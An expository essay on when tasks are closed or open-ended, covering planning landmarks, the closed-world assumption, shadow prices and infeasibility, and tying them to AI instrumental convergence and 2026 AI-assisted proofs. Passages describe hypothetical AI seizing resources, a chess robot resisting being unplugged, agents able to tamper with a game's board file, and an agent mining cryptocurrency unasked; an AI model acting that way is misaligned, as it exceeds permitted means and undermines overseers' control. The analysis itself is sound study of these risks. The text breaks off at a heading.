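# Narrow Tasks and Open-Ended Subgoals: Which Tasks Can Be Completed in a Closed World

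## What makes a task closed, and what makes a subgoal open-ended

A closed task is one that a solver can finish with the means and information that come with it. A sudoku is closed because the solver needs only the grid, the digits already in it and the rule about repeats, and the task is over once the grid is filled correctly. Most work that people assign to each other is less self-contained. Someone organising a conference or speeding up a slow website will eventually want things that weren't mentioned in the assignment, such as money, a password, an expert's opinion or a change to a colleague's settings. Getting them becomes a subgoal, an aim that the solver takes on only because it helps with the assigned one. A subgoal is open-ended when the task statement doesn't specify the means for reaching it, or doesn't specify how much is enough.

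Researchers in several fields encountered this distinction independently. Database theorists had to decide when a computer may treat a missing record as a "no". Researchers in automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that lead to a goal, wanted to know which intermediate steps every plan must include. From about 2008, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argued that a capable machine would seek resources and information for almost any goal. Their argument has become a practical concern as AI agents have spread. These systems work toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line and observing the results.

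### The four parts of a task

A task consists of a goal, the actions the solver may take, the information supplied, and a rule for when the work is done. Automated planning makes all of these explicit. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a planning task as a triple (A, I, G). A is a finite set of actions, each defined by the facts it requires beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. I is the set of facts true at the start, and G is the set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is any sequence of actions from A that leads from I to a state containing all of G. G also determines the stopping rule, because the work is done when every fact in G holds.

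An ordinary office instruction such as "Write a report on why sales fell last quarter, and have it ready by Friday" can turn out to be open in any of the four parts, even though it sounds precise.

The goal is to explain the fall in sales, but nobody has said how thorough the explanation must be. One page with a likely cause would fit the description, and so would forty pages with a cause that the writer has checked against three years of orders. Nobody has said whether the writer may telephone former customers, buy a market survey or ask for the raw order records. The information is a folder of sales figures, and the writer can't tell from it whether they include returned goods. The Friday deadline limits the time available but doesn't define when the work is complete, so a writer with a decent draft on Wednesday could still improve it for two more days.

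The manager could close every part of the task by writing, "List the five product lines with the largest fall, using only the attached spreadsheet, and send the list once the totals match." The remaining work is clerical, but the manager loses the chance to learn why sales fell if the reason isn't in the spreadsheet.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) gives a similar but stricter list of conditions. A well-structured problem has a definite criterion for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent every state, every legal move and any knowledge it might acquire while solving the problem. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of those actions with complete accuracy. All of this must be possible with a practicable amount of computation. Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions.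 Simon includes ice and camel's hides among the materials an architect might consider, to show that nobody could list every alternative in advance.

Even chess is only partly well structured. Choosing one move by a fixed scoring formula is a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. This seems true of the office report too. Whether a task is closed depends mostly on the person who states it, who can close one part and leave another open.

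### Treating what is not listed as absent

Preparing a task this way depends on a convention for interpreting missing information. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) gave the convention its standard form, the closed-world assumption, which treats an elementary statement as false if it cannot be proved from the database. In Reiter's example, anyone who finds no entry in an airline's flight table for a flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities, so the airline need not store the enormous list of connections that do not exist. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry does not show that a statement is false. Suppose a school's table shows that teachers a and b teach a certain student but has no such entry for c and d. Asked who does not teach the student, a closed-world system answers "c and d", while an open-world system cannot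 name anyone.

Reiter states that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce contradictions. If a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", neither P(a) nor P(b) can be proved, so the convention makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Similarly, given a note reading "the figures on returns are with either finance or the warehouse", a writer who treated everything unproved as false would conclude that neither department has them. Reiter showed that this contradiction never arises in consistent Horn databases, which are made up of plain facts and if-then rules without "either/or" conclusions. A closed reading therefore suits a list of facts well but a known gap in the facts badly.

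A closed world has to exclude more than unlisted facts. In a later paper, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) set out a separate assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Planning also limits the actions to a fixed set A. In a fully closed world, only the listed facts, objects and actions matter to the task.

McCarthy (1980) shows what happens without that agreement in *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A man who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't exclude one either. When the puzzler excludes bridges, he proposes a helicopter. McCarthy argues that logic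 alone cannot refute him, and that there would always be another exclusion to add. People close the puzzle by assuming that no relevant objects exist beyond those that follow from the statement and common sense. McCarthy formalizes this habit as circumscription. It works as a rule in puzzles, but on a real riverbank it yields only a conjecture that there is no bridge, which someone should check.

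The setting therefore matters when judging a solver. Suggesting a bridge is unhelpful at a puzzle evening but sensible on an expedition, even if the task is worded identically.

### Open in means, open in amount

The man has a finite aim, which is to have six people on the far bank, but his task is open in means because any action might achieve it. Someone playing pinball for the highest possible score can use only the flippers, but that task is open in amount because no score is enough.

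Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish these two senses. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* reserves the word "task" for goals that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, a limited time and a limited effort, so making as many paperclips as possible does not qualify. This definition requires closure only in amount. Whether filling a single cauldron qualifies depends on how the solver treats doubt about having succeeded. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, deliberately combines both senses in the request to "just" paint all the world's cars pink. A solver might paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, which is a failure over amount, or use cheaper white paint under pink light, which is a failure over means (and arguably over the goal). Yudkowsky would have the AI control only the resources the painting needs and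 ask the user before taking on new ones.

A closed goal can have open-ended subgoals. The office task calls for exactly one report, but the subgoal "find out why customers left" is open both ways, because any source might help and no number of interviews is clearly enough. Open-ended subgoals fall into three kinds. The solver may acquire resources (such as money, computing time, access rights or other people's labour), gather information, or change its environment, for instance by removing an obstacle or stopping another process from interfering. One action can belong to more than one kind, as when the solver spends money on a survey to get information. In such cases, it helps to ask what the solver wanted the action to achieve.

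### Required, useful and idle means

Whether a solver has a reason to pursue a subgoal depends on what the subgoal contributes. A subgoal is required if every successful plan includes it, useful if it raises the chance or quality of success, and idle otherwise. If the cause of the fall in sales shows up only in the raw order records, getting access to them is required. Calling a former customer is probably useful, and getting a faster laptop is probably idle.

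Planning researchers call a fact a landmark if it holds at some point in every valid plan, which gives an exact test for "required". Formally, Hoffmann and colleagues define a fact L as a landmark of the task (A, I, G) if, for every action sequence ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that reaches G from I, L is true after the first i actions for some i from 0 to n. In an example from *The LAMA Planner* (2014), a box must go from one city to another, trucks drive only within a city, and the first city's airport is at location C. "The box is at C" and "the box is in the plane" are both landmarks because each must become true whatever route the truck takes.

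One way to apply the test to a fact that is false at the start is to remove every action that would make it true and check whether the remaining actions can still reach the goal. If they can't, the fact is a landmark. This is easy for one box and two cities, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

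A fact that is true at the start is trivially a landmark, since i may be 0, so a landmark gives the solver something to obtain only if it is missing from I. Often a task requires one of a group of facts, but no particular one. With two planes at the airport, "the box is in one plane or the other" is a landmark, but the box being in a particular plane is not. Similarly, a project may require £5,000 without requiring that it come from a loan, a grant or a sale in particular. If the task has no solution, every fact passes the test because there is no valid plan to serve as a counterexample, so the test can't identify what is required.

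Most importantly, lengthening the list of actions A can remove landmarks but never add them, because a new action can create new plans but never removes old ones. In the river puzzle, "somebody is in the boat" is a landmark when only the rowboat is available, but not once a bridge is added. The more open a task is in its means, the fewer particular things it strictly requires, and the more the solver's behaviour depends on what is merely useful.

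### The instrumental convergence thesis

The best-known argument about AI subgoals also concerns usefulness. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that the argument covers any system that picks the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal, regardless of how engineers built it. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal, so such a system will try to acquire them.

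Omohundro's standing example is a chess robot. In the version that Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives, the robot has reason to acquire computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Systems like it will also seek information, by trade, spying or better sensors. And since a robot without power wins no games, it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. All three kinds of subgoal are there. (Omohundro's further drive toward self-improvement fits the scheme less neatly, because what changes is the solver itself.)

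Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name and a more careful wording. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, attaining any of several things would increase the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, without any drive to file them. The phrase "increase the chances" makes this a thesis about useful means. A claim that nearly all goals strictly require some particular resource would fail if those goals could be achieved another way. But a useful means is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Bostrom grants, for example, that an agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little need for knowledge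 of its own. "Wide range" also allows for exceptions, and later theorems on power-seeking and decision-theoretic studies such as Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* address how extensive they are.

More steel would clearly help a solver whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but it's much less obvious what a solver with a narrow task, such as producing one correct spreadsheet, would do with extra resources once it has the spreadsheet. If narrow tasks give rise to no open-ended subgoals, then assigning only narrow tasks would be an easy safety measure. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky sees the appeal of this approach, since activities of limited scope may need only limited powers. But he thinks becoming more effective is useful in so many places that designers would have to block the tendency to do so in all of them.

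Omohundro's chess robot doesn't settle the question, though people often cite it as if it did. It gets its reward for winning as many games as possible, so its goal is limited to chess but sets no limit on the number of wins. It also acts in the physical world with no fixed list of moves, so its means are open too. A program that has to win one game by legal moves is a different case. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, bases an objection on this case. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space that its designers defined, and that it makes no sense to suppose extra computing power would lead the program to look for means outside that space.

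For a program that can only output legal chess moves, the objection is correct. The post concedes that a program with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes, but dismisses that case as begging the question, because the designers would have put those tactics within reach themselves. That case is now the ordinary one for agents. An agent that plays chess through a command line can send a legal move, but if its permissions allow, it can also read the opponent program's files or edit the file that stores the board. Nobody had to teach it these tactics, because access to the command line already makes them possible. Whether agents actually use them is an empirical question.

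Much of the evidence on this comes from agentic benchmarks, in which researchers score agents on sets of tasks in a software environment. The author of a task typically writes an instruction, supplies some files, sets a limit on time or steps, and provides a program to check the outcome. The wording of the instruction and the permissions of the machine separately limit what the agent can do. Where the machine permits more than the author had in mind, the agent is in the position of the man at the river, and an option the author didn't consider may actually be available.

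## When more of a resource would improve the result

A solver that can obtain extra money, time or computing power has a reason to do so only if the extra amount would improve its result. Analysts can calculate whether it would using constrained optimisation, a method from operations research, the mathematical study of how to make the best decisions with limited resources. An analyst writes down a quantity to maximise (the objective) and the limits on what the solver can do (the constraints), finds the best plan, then loosens one limit slightly and checks whether a better plan becomes possible.

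### A workshop with three limits

Suppose a pottery makes bowls and tiles. A batch of bowls earns £300 and a batch of tiles £500. Bowls take an hour per batch on the wheel, which is free for 4 hours a week, and tiles take two hours per batch in a press, which is free for 12. Both then go to a glazer, who works 18 hours a week and spends three hours on a batch of bowls and two on a batch of tiles. With x batches of bowls, y batches of tiles and profit in hundreds of pounds, the owner wants to maximise 3x + 5y subject to:

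- x ≤ 4 (wheel)
- 2y ≤ 12 (press)
- 3x + 2y ≤ 18 (glazing)

Neither x nor y can fall below zero, but either can be a fraction, which means that a batch carries over to the next week. This is a linear programme, because x and y are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together. If a problem like this one has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner of the region that the limits enclose. This region has five corners, with these profits in hundreds of pounds: 0 for making nothing, 12 for four batches of bowls, 27 for four of bowls and three of tiles, 30 for six of tiles, and 36 for two of bowls and six of tiles. The best plan is therefore x = 2 and y = 6, for a profit of £3,600.

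That plan uses all the available hours of the press and the glazer. Their limits are binding constraints, meaning that the best solution reaches them and would improve if they were looser. The wheel runs for only 2 of its 4 hours, so its limit has a slack of 2 hours.

The shadow price of a resource is how much the best achievable result improves when the resource's limit rises by one unit. With 13 press hours instead of 12, the owner can make 6.5 batches of tiles. That leaves the glazer time for only 1.67 batches of bowls, but profit rises from 36 to 37.5, so the shadow price of press time is 1.5. An extra hour of glazing allows another third of a batch of bowls and raises profit by 1. An extra hour on the wheel adds nothing, because two hours there go unused.

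These prices can also be used to prove that no plan makes a profit above 36. Multiplying the press limit by its price of 1.5 gives 3y ≤ 18. Adding the glazing limit, whose price is 1, gives 3x + 5y ≤ 36, and the left-hand side is the profit. Every linear programme that has a best plan also has a set of prices that can be used in this way to prove that the plan is best.

The zero price of wheel time follows from complementary slackness, the rule that for each limit, either the slack or the shadow price must be zero. More of a resource that isn't fully used is therefore worth nothing, though a fully used resource can also have a shadow price of zero. An agent that tried hard to get more wheel time would need a motive other than profit. The Instrumental Choices benchmark, described in the next section, has a permitted-but-useless condition that resembles the spare wheel hours.

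Shadow prices can also test whether an unlisted action would improve the plan. Suppose someone proposes making vases, which take one press hour and two glazing hours per batch. Those hours are worth £150 + £200 = £350 in their present use, so vases improve the plan only if a batch earns more than £350. In tasks that are open in means, a solver may discover many unlisted actions, but most of them will fail a test like this one.

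An owner who wants to maximise profit would therefore pay up to £150 for another press hour, up to £100 for another glazing hour and nothing for more time on the wheel. If press time costs £200 an hour, the owner shouldn't buy any, even though the press is a bottleneck. But an agent that spends its employer's money, and whose goal doesn't count that spending, has a reason to acquire more of any resource that would improve the result, whatever it costs.

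How much is worth buying depends on which resources are for sale. If the owner can add only press time, the gains end at 18 hours, when profit reaches 45 and the glazer is working only on tiles. If the owner can buy both press time and glazing time for less than they add, the gains never end, because one more hour of each allows another half batch of tiles and adds 2.5, however large the pottery already is.

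### From a maximum to a target

Now suppose the owner wants a profit of at least 30 and doesn't care about anything above that. This is satisficing, or accepting any result that meets a set standard. Six batches of tiles meet the target exactly and leave the glazer with six free hours. Two batches of bowls and 4.8 of tiles also meet it, with time to spare on all three resources, so more capacity wouldn't improve the result.

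With the hours available, 36 is the highest target the owner can reach, and only one plan reaches it. A target of 40 is 4 too high. Based on the shadow prices, reaching it would take 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.67, more press hours, 4 more glazing hours, or a mixture of the two. The pottery, its equipment and its prices are the same in every row of this table, and only the wording of the goal changes.

| Goal | Extra wheel time | Extra press time | Extra glazing time |
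|---|---|---|---|
| As much profit as possible | idle | useful | useful |
| At least 30 | idle | idle | idle |
| At least 36 | idle | idle | idle |
| At least 40 | idle | required, unless glazing time grows enough | required, unless press time grows enough |

With a target of 40, neither resource is required by itself, just as neither plane was in the airport example. A new action, such as raising the price of tiles, might remove any need for extra hours.

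A target removes the reason to acquire more only if the solver has no other preference. Suppose the owner wants a profit of 33 and would also like to use as little of the glazer's time as possible. The best plan makes six batches of tiles and one of bowls, which takes 15 glazing hours. One more press hour would save 1.5 of those hours, so the owner again has a reason to want more press time. People often add such preferences to their requests, with words such as "quickly" or "cheaply", and a solver may have been trained to prefer speed even when the request doesn't mention it. An owner who expected faults would also want some spare capacity. A target of 36 is comfortably within reach if the press runs without faults, but losing an hour of press time would put it out of reach.

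### Where the prices stop working

A shadow price is accurate only over a range. An extra hour of press time is worth 1.5 when the pottery has between 6 and 18 hours of it, 2.5 below 6 hours, and nothing above 18. The shadow price of glazing time is 1 between 12 and 24 hours. An analyst who multiplied 1.5 by 20 extra press hours would predict a gain of 30, but the true gain is 9.

Acquiring one resource can also change the value of another. Once the glazer has more than 24 hours, the wheel becomes a bottleneck, and extra wheel time goes from being worth nothing to being worth £300 an hour. So an analyst who finds that an agent has no use for a resource has to repeat the calculation whenever the agent acquires something new.

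Adding more of a lumpy resource doesn't improve the result smoothly. Suppose the kiln accepts only whole batches. Then a thirteenth press hour adds nothing, because half a batch of tiles can't go in. A fourteenth lets the owner make seven batches of tiles and one of bowls, for 38. Reaching 40 now takes four extra press hours instead of 2.67, or six extra glazing hours instead of four. Many resources that AI agents might acquire are also lumpy. Half a password is useless, and a permission is either granted or withheld. The way to test whether such a resource would improve the result is to solve the task with and without it and compare.

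### Goals with a definite finish and an unknown cost

A proof is even more all-or-nothing. Half a proof of a conjecture usually doesn't count, and nobody can say in advance how much work a full proof will take. The best-known thought experiment about open-ended subgoals involves proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In the version in the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium, a material for computing, and wipes out humanity in the process. The page credits the idea "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, whose machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the solar-system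 version widely known.

The goal in this story is closed in amount, because one proof is enough. The machine still has a reason to get more computing, because the amount needed is uncertain and more computing raises the chance of success. Suppose every extra pound of computing has the same chance of finding the proof if the earlier pounds have failed, and that success takes £1 million on average. The chance of success with a budget of C million pounds is then 1 − e^(−C). If the proof is worth V million pounds to the machine, and it must buy all the computing in advance, it should stop buying when another pound adds less than a pound of expected value, which happens at C = ln V. The best budget is about £2.3 million for a proof worth £10 million and about £6.9 million for one worth £1 billion, so making the proof a hundred times more valuable only triples the spending.

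That reassuring result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the solver pays for the computing. If computing is free to the solver, more is always worth having. This is true of Minsky's machine, which has no other use for the matter and whose goal doesn't count the loss to everyone else. The second is that the solver must commit to a budget beforehand. If it can pay as it goes, and each pound keeps the same chance of success, then a solver that had reason to start never has reason to give up. In practice, repeated failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked, or that no proof exists. But the instruction "prove the Riemann hypothesis" gives a stopping point only for success.

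The thought experiment gained a real counterpart on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The rule for success was unusually exact. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checkers had to establish that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the theorem as stated, and that it doesn't rely on a bug in Lean. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the two bodies that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that the proof is correct.

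The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The task "prove it" was already complete. The shorter version was progress on a different task, writing a proof that people can follow, and there is no particular length at which that task is complete.

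### Who set the computing budgets

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems on which the main result hadn't improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports the company's figure of less than $2,000 in computing for each, but points out that it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. This omission makes the cost of a closed goal harder to estimate, because a list of successes leaves out the searches that found nothing.

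The same month, Anthropic described a request to Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model went through 650 unsuccessful ideas, then coordinated about 60 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem), and generated 31 million tokens, or word fragments. Claude didn't resolve the hypothesis, but it produced a lesser theorem that raised the share of the function's relevant zeros known to lie where Riemann predicted from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. It offered to write this up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude was attempting the same task as the agent in the thought experiment, and when it failed, it finished by reporting what it had. This is only one run, and it doesn't show what Claude would have done with a way to obtain more computing.

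OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the clearest record of a budget. It describes how the company settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. They launched groups of agents on all the open problems in the set and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents then worked for about 50 hours and solved a related question about fluids without viscosity.

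Because of that success, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents onto it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when it became available, and used a coding tool to pass the most useful insights between groups. The group that solved the problem ran about 10,000 agents at once. It found the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, so the work took at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century for one agent running nonstop. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

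The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different.

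People made every budget decision in that account. They used judgment to estimate where another thousand agents would help most and moved them there, which is a form of shadow-price reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Some of the reasons for these decisions weren't mathematical. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on hearing that a rival's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Parallel computing is valuable to people who want to find out quickly, even if a smaller group of agents might have reached the same proof later.

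Much less is public about the budget for the Riemann proof. Alpöge announced it without disclosing how much of Anthropic's computing it used, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extras for a smaller mathematical project, and guesses from the size of the output that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that would be more than $1 million. A person clearly led the search. In a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he brought the work to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The statement's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished theorem on 16 November.

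### A solver free to set its own budget

If OpenAI's spending is any guide, a famous problem can be solved with a few million dollars of computing, a tiny fraction of the world's supply. The cost of the Riemann proof is still unknown, but it clearly didn't require a planet's worth of resources. A solver that had known this in advance would have had no reason to use the solar system's resources, but nobody knew it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A solver with similar doubts and free access to computing could reasonably have gathered far more than it turned out to need. The thought experiment depends on that initial uncertainty,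 so the low final cost doesn't refute it.

The agents' good behaviour is also weak evidence that they wouldn't seize resources if they ran short and had the chance. The Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI says it kept them monitored and isolated throughout. They had little opportunity to seize anything, and staff kept adding computing power before the agents had a reason to look for more.

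Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning, calling the hypothesis an "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. They disagree about how capable the systems are. In the thought experiment, a more capable solver will find more ways to obtain computing, but whether it has a reason to use them depends on whether taking resources counts against it, whether it has been told when to give up, and whether it values leaving resources to others.

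In the 2026 projects, the push for more computing came from the companies that ran them. OpenAI's staff saw that extra agents might bring a proof closer and supplied thousands of them. Unlike Minsky's machine, the staff had other uses for the computers and had to pay for them. To learn what agents do when they can choose, researchers need cases in which an agent could reach computing that nobody had assigned to its task. A later section describes one such case, in which the ROME agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked.

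## When the task cannot be done with the means given

The pottery could not make a profit of 40 with the hours it had. That target was an infeasible task, which no permitted sequence of actions can complete. A solver can finish a feasible task without a useful resource, but an infeasible task has to change before any solver can finish it. The landmark test does not help when no valid plan exists, but operations research and automated planning have other ways to find what must change.

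### Limits that cannot all hold

Suppose a job needs ten hours of machine time, the deadline is six hours away and only one machine is available. The machine can supply at most six hours by then, so the job cannot be finished on time. These three constraints form an irreducible infeasible subset, which Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, defines as an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed. A larger problem may contain several such sets of different sizes.

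Each constraint points to a different subgoal:

- If the job can be smaller, the subgoal is to cut it to six hours of work.
- If the deadline can move, the subgoal is to obtain four more hours.
- If there can be more machines, the subgoal is to get a second one. That makes twelve machine-hours available, which is enough if the job can run on two machines at once.

These repairs are equally good mathematically, but they differ in who can make them. Only the people who want the job done can agree to a smaller job or a later deadline, whereas the solver may be able to get a machine without asking anyone. A solver that prefers repairs it can make by itself will therefore tend to seek resources.

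A real task has many more constraints, most of which have nothing to do with the failure. The deletion filter is one way to find the ones that do. An analyst removes one constraint and checks whether the rest can all be met. If they still can't, that constraint stays out. If they can, it goes back in. Suppose the job also has a generous electricity budget and must save its output on a shared drive. Removing these two constraints leaves the job impossible, so both stay out. Removing any one of the deadline, the single machine or the job's size makes the rest feasible, so those three remain at the end.

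The filter needs a reliable test of feasibility. Linear programmes have one, but Chinneck notes that for many nonlinear problems, failing to find a solution with software doesn't prove that none exists. Similarly, when an AI agent has been failing at a task for an hour, that usually doesn't prove the task is impossible.

Fixing one conflict can also expose another. Suppose each machine needs a software licence and the company has only one licence. The job's size, the deadline and the single licence then form another irreducible infeasible subset. Because the filter returns one subset at a time, Chinneck describes a cycle of finding a subset, repairing it and checking again. A solver that follows this cycle might get a second machine, discover that it won't run without a licence, and then look for one. Shrinking the job or moving the deadline would have settled both conflicts. Finding the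 fewest constraints to drop is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A solver that instead repairs conflicts as they come up can easily acquire more than it needed to.

An analyst can also make a constraint elastic instead of dropping it, which means letting it stretch and measuring by how much. Here the deadline would have to stretch by four hours, the job shrink by four hours, or the number of machines grow by two-thirds. Somebody has to decide how much each kind of stretch matters, because adding hours to machines makes no sense. Minimising the raw total would mean adding machine capacity only because two-thirds is less than four. Some optimisation software also lets the user mark constraints that the search must never remove. If the manager marks the single machine, only the job's size and the deadline can change. A workplace rule against borrowing other teams' machines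 has the same purpose, but it works only if the solver obeys it.

### Excuses

In the planning notation (A, I, G), there are three ways to make an unsolvable task solvable: weaken the goal G, change the starting facts I or add to the actions A. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, concentrate on the starting facts. They imagine a household robot in the living room that is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. It would be more helpful for the robot to explain that it could do the job if the door were unlocked than just to admit failure. They define an excuse as a small change to the starting facts, or an added object, that would make a plan possible. An excuse may not alter the facts that the goal is about, so the robot can't suppose that the table was already tidy.

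In their worked example, a robot in room 0 must get to room 1. Door 1 leads there and door 2 leads to room 2, but both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Many excuses would make the task possible. Supposing that both keys are in room 0 is unacceptable, because one would be enough. Supposing that door 1 is unlocked is acceptable but not good, because the robot could unlock it if it had the key, so the missing key is the deeper explanation. If several good excuses remain, the perfect one is the one with the lowest penalty, based on penalties that somebody has assigned to the changes.

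A person can use a good excuse to see where to help, and the robot can use it to decide what to pursue if nobody helps. When the robot reasons back from the door to the key, and from the key to its location, it produces a chain of subgoals that nobody assigned. Göbelbecker and colleagues mention both uses, asking a human for help and exploring possible repairs.

The paper's planner makes the closed-world assumption. In the robotics project behind the paper, the vision system often failed to detect an object on a table, and the planner then found no plan even though the object was there. The task was infeasible only in the robot's description of the world, so the right fix was to look again.

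If an excuse may add any number of new objects, whether one exists is undecidable for the richer of the two planning languages studied, which means that no procedure can answer the question in every case. A solver that may consider unlimited new resources therefore can't always determine whether they would help. With a reasonable cap on new objects, deciding whether an excuse exists is no harder than ordinary planning.

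### Solutions the solver doesn't know about

Sometimes a task has a solution, but the solver isn't aware of the objects or actions involved. *MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) proposes such tasks as a challenge for AI. The name comes from a 1980s television series about a secret agent who escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. An earlier paper, *The MacGyver Test* (2017), gives the formal definition. An agent's world contains every state it could perceive and every action it could perform, and its subdomain is the part of that world it knows about. In a MacGyver problem, the agent can reach the goal in its world but not in its subdomain, so it has to extend the subdomain by observing, experimenting or taking advice.

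In one example, an agent must tighten a screw but the screwdriver is missing. None of the actions it knows will work, but it can still succeed if it realises that a coin fits the screw's slot.

Recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it impractical for all but small problems. A stuck agent therefore usually can't tell whether it lacks the means to do the task or just hasn't worked out how to use them, and at some point it has to stop without proof that the task is impossible.

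Anyone would want a rescue robot to think of using the coin. But the definition depends only on what the agent can do, so it treats a coin on the bench the same as a screwdriver in a colleague's unlocked drawer. In the other example, which is closer to the borderline, an agent must move a block without touching it, and succeeds by covering the block with a towel and pushing. That is a good solution if the rule was meant to prevent fingerprints, but a bad one if it was meant to protect a fragile block.

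### Stop, weaken the goal or widen the means

A solver that cannot complete its task with the means given can stop and report the problem, weaken the goal, or look for other means. With the ten-hour job, it could tell the manager that the deadline is impossible, deliver six hours' worth of results, or find another machine. It can also combine these by delivering what it has and explaining what is missing. Weakening the goal is honest only if the solver admits it, rather than presenting six hours' worth of results as the whole job.

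To choose sensibly, the solver has to notice that the task is infeasible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this by taking tasks that came with a fixed list of tools and removing the tools that three different models had all used when they succeeded. This produced 1,036 tasks. A tool that appears in every observed success isn't necessarily required, so two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and judged 94.7% of them infeasible.

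Nine models had to decide whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Carrying on to failure used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Results were much better when one model planned the work and another carried it out, and the best pair wrongly continued in 2.6% of cases. This is probably because the planner has to list the tools it needs before the other model uses them.

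Some models gave correct answers to tasks that were supposed to be impossible. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because it had seen the answer in training. They also warn that their method depends on a closed list of tools, because removing a tool doesn't guarantee that a task is infeasible if the agent can find new ones.

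### When the official route is blocked

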